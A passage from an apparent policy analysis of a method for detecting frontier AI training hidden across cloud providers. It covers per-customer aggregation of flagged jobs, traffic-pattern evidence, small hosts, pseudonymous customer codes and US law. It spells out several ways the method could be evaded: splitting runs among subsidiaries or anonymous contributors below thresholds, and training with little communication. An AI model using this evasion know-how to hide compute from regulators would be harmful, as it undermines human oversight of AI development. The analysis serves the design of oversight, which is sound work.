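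The proposed speed limit would be low enough that a frontier run staying under it would take three or four years, by which time the model would be out of date. For a run of 10^26 FLOP to take three years, the limit would have to be about 10^18 FLOP/s, the peak speed of roughly 1,000 H100s.

The second stage takes all the flagged jobs of one customer, from every provider, and proceeds as follows:

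1. Add together jobs that run one after another.
2. Add together jobs that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data.
3. Add together combinations of the two.
4. If any total exceeds the legal threshold or the speed limit, inspect the customer.

Applied to the example run, the first stage flags all ten jobs. The second adds them up at the chips' peak speed:

10 × 2,900 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP

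The true figure is 10^26, because the chips run at 40% of their peak. But Seferis and Fist want an overestimate at this stage, since they would rather inspect a harmless customer than miss a dangerous one.

Even assuming its hardware runs at peak speed, each provider sees a job of only about a quarter of the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Providers could calculate the total only by sharing their records.

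Seferis and Fist conclude that detecting training is probably feasible and practical. They argue that a customer can disguise training only by adding other activity, which can't reduce the computing that training needs. But they tested none of this, and they note that the published records of cloud jobs don't represent frontier training, so the method's false alarm rate is unknown.

A great many jobs could reach 10^24 FLOP, and only a small number of them would be parts of a hidden frontier run. A job of that size takes about 116 H100s running at peak speed for 100 days, which would cost some $560,000 to rent at $2 per chip-hour. The world's stock of chips in September 2026, about 42 million H100-equivalents by the earlier estimate, could run more than 350,000 such jobs at once.

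### Would the traffic give it away?

Step 2 depends on sites exchanging noticeable amounts of data. Seferis and Fist argue that even if this traffic were cut 1,000-fold, a frontier run would still produce enough to detect, and the exchanges would follow a regular pattern. They suggest setting the limit a few orders of magnitude below the traffic of ordinary training.

Covenant-72B's figures show how much that choice matters. With ordinary training, each contributor would have sent and received about 580 GB at each of about 165,000 steps, or 95,000 terabytes over the run. A contributor who stayed throughout actually exchanged about 40 GB in each of about 5,500 rounds, or 220 terabytes. A limit 100 times below ordinary traffic would have missed that contributor, while one 1,000 times below would have caught it. But a company that stores video could easily move 220 terabytes in the same 81 days,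 so the lower limit would also catch many innocent customers.

The regular pattern of traffic may be better evidence. Covenant-72B's contributors exchanged data in a burst about every 21 minutes, and few other kinds of work would keep that up for weeks. Decoupled DiLoCo sends the model in fragments, which spreads the traffic out, so its pattern would be fainter. But all its sites communicate with one central program, so a body with all the landlords' and cloud providers' records could notice ten customers exchanging data with the same address.

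That would be especially useful if the ten customers were subsidiaries with different names. The method adds up jobs for one customer at a time, so it works only if the ten are already known to belong together. Seferis and Fist assume this identification is already in place and write that cloud companies are "already required" to verify their customers. In the United States, this requirement was only a proposal.

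They acknowledge that the method could fail if the parts of a training run hardly communicate. Bittensor's Teutonic contest, in which contributors passed on only finished models, has since come close to this. The contributors would look to the central body like unrelated customers with unrelated jobs.

In reinforcement learning, the machines that attempt tasks exchange data throughout the run, so they would look much like machines that serve users. This conflicts with Seferis and Fist's expectation that a training job exchanges no data with the outside world and that any traffic is therefore suspicious.

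### A few large providers, or many small ones?

The method assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies can run frontier training. If so, sharing records is fairly easy, because the central body deals with a few large firms that already keep good records. The assumption is still fairly accurate for the very largest runs.

It poorly describes runs near the legal thresholds. A 10^26 FLOP run needs only 29,000 H100s, and companies outside the five biggest owners have about 12 million H100-equivalents. Divided among hosts with 2,900 each, those would supply more than 4,000 hosts. The real number of hosts is surely much smaller, because CoreWeave and similar companies own large fleets, but it is more than ten. HIVE's planned 2,000 GPUs would supply most of one site in the example run.

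Small hosts also have less reason to cooperate than large cloud companies, which have compliance departments and depend less on any one customer. A former miner with a single hall and debts to suppliers may not want to question the tenant whose rent pays for both.

If Nvidia's dealers can refuse to sell to hosts that have Chinese customers, they could also require hosts to keep records as a condition of sale. That would reach thousands of hosts through a few companies, though the Super Micro case shows the risk of relying on sellers alone.

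The method would miss networks that pay anonymous contributors, because each contributor's compute would fall below its limits. A Covenant-72B contributor's eight B200s could perform at most about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP in 81 days, well below the first-stage limit of 10^24, and their speed was a small fraction of the speed limit. A provider would therefore have classified the job as "non-training" and reported nothing. Providers would also report nothing if 350 such contributors together trained a model with 10^25 FLOP.

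Seferis and Fist mention small pieces only as a way to make training that exchanges little data harder to detect. In this case, small pieces alone would defeat the method, however much data they exchanged. A host could still answer questions about a contributor, since someone has to pay for half a million dollars' worth of chips, but the regulator would have to know which contributor to ask about.

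### Customers' secrets

Hosts promise their customers confidentiality, and developers have good reasons to want it. A competitor that knows the size and timing of a training run can infer when a new model is coming. Some of the largest cloud companies are competitors, since Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent computing power to other developers while building their own models. Sending records to a central body is therefore more acceptable than having the providers exchange them directly.

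Seferis and Fist would replace customers' names with codes. This hides a customer's identity only from people who can't look up the code. Every provider also has to use the same code for the same customer, or the customer's records can't be combined across providers. Someone therefore has to keep the list matching names to codes, and check which companies own which others before assigning the codes.

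They also suggest that providers might start sharing voluntarily, but American law complicates this. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids cloud companies to give customer records to the government without a legal demand or the customer's consent, though it restricts sharing with private parties less. The Patriot Act addresses a similar problem for banks by protecting them from lawsuits when they share information about suspected money laundering with each other. Congress could give cloud companies the same protection for sharing information about suspected compute structuring.

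The records would still not show what a job was for. An inspector could demand the code and data, but these are a developer's most valuable secrets. Alternatively, secure hardware could confirm facts about a job, such as whether it was a training run, without revealing the rest. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that building this into AI chips and servers would take two to four years.
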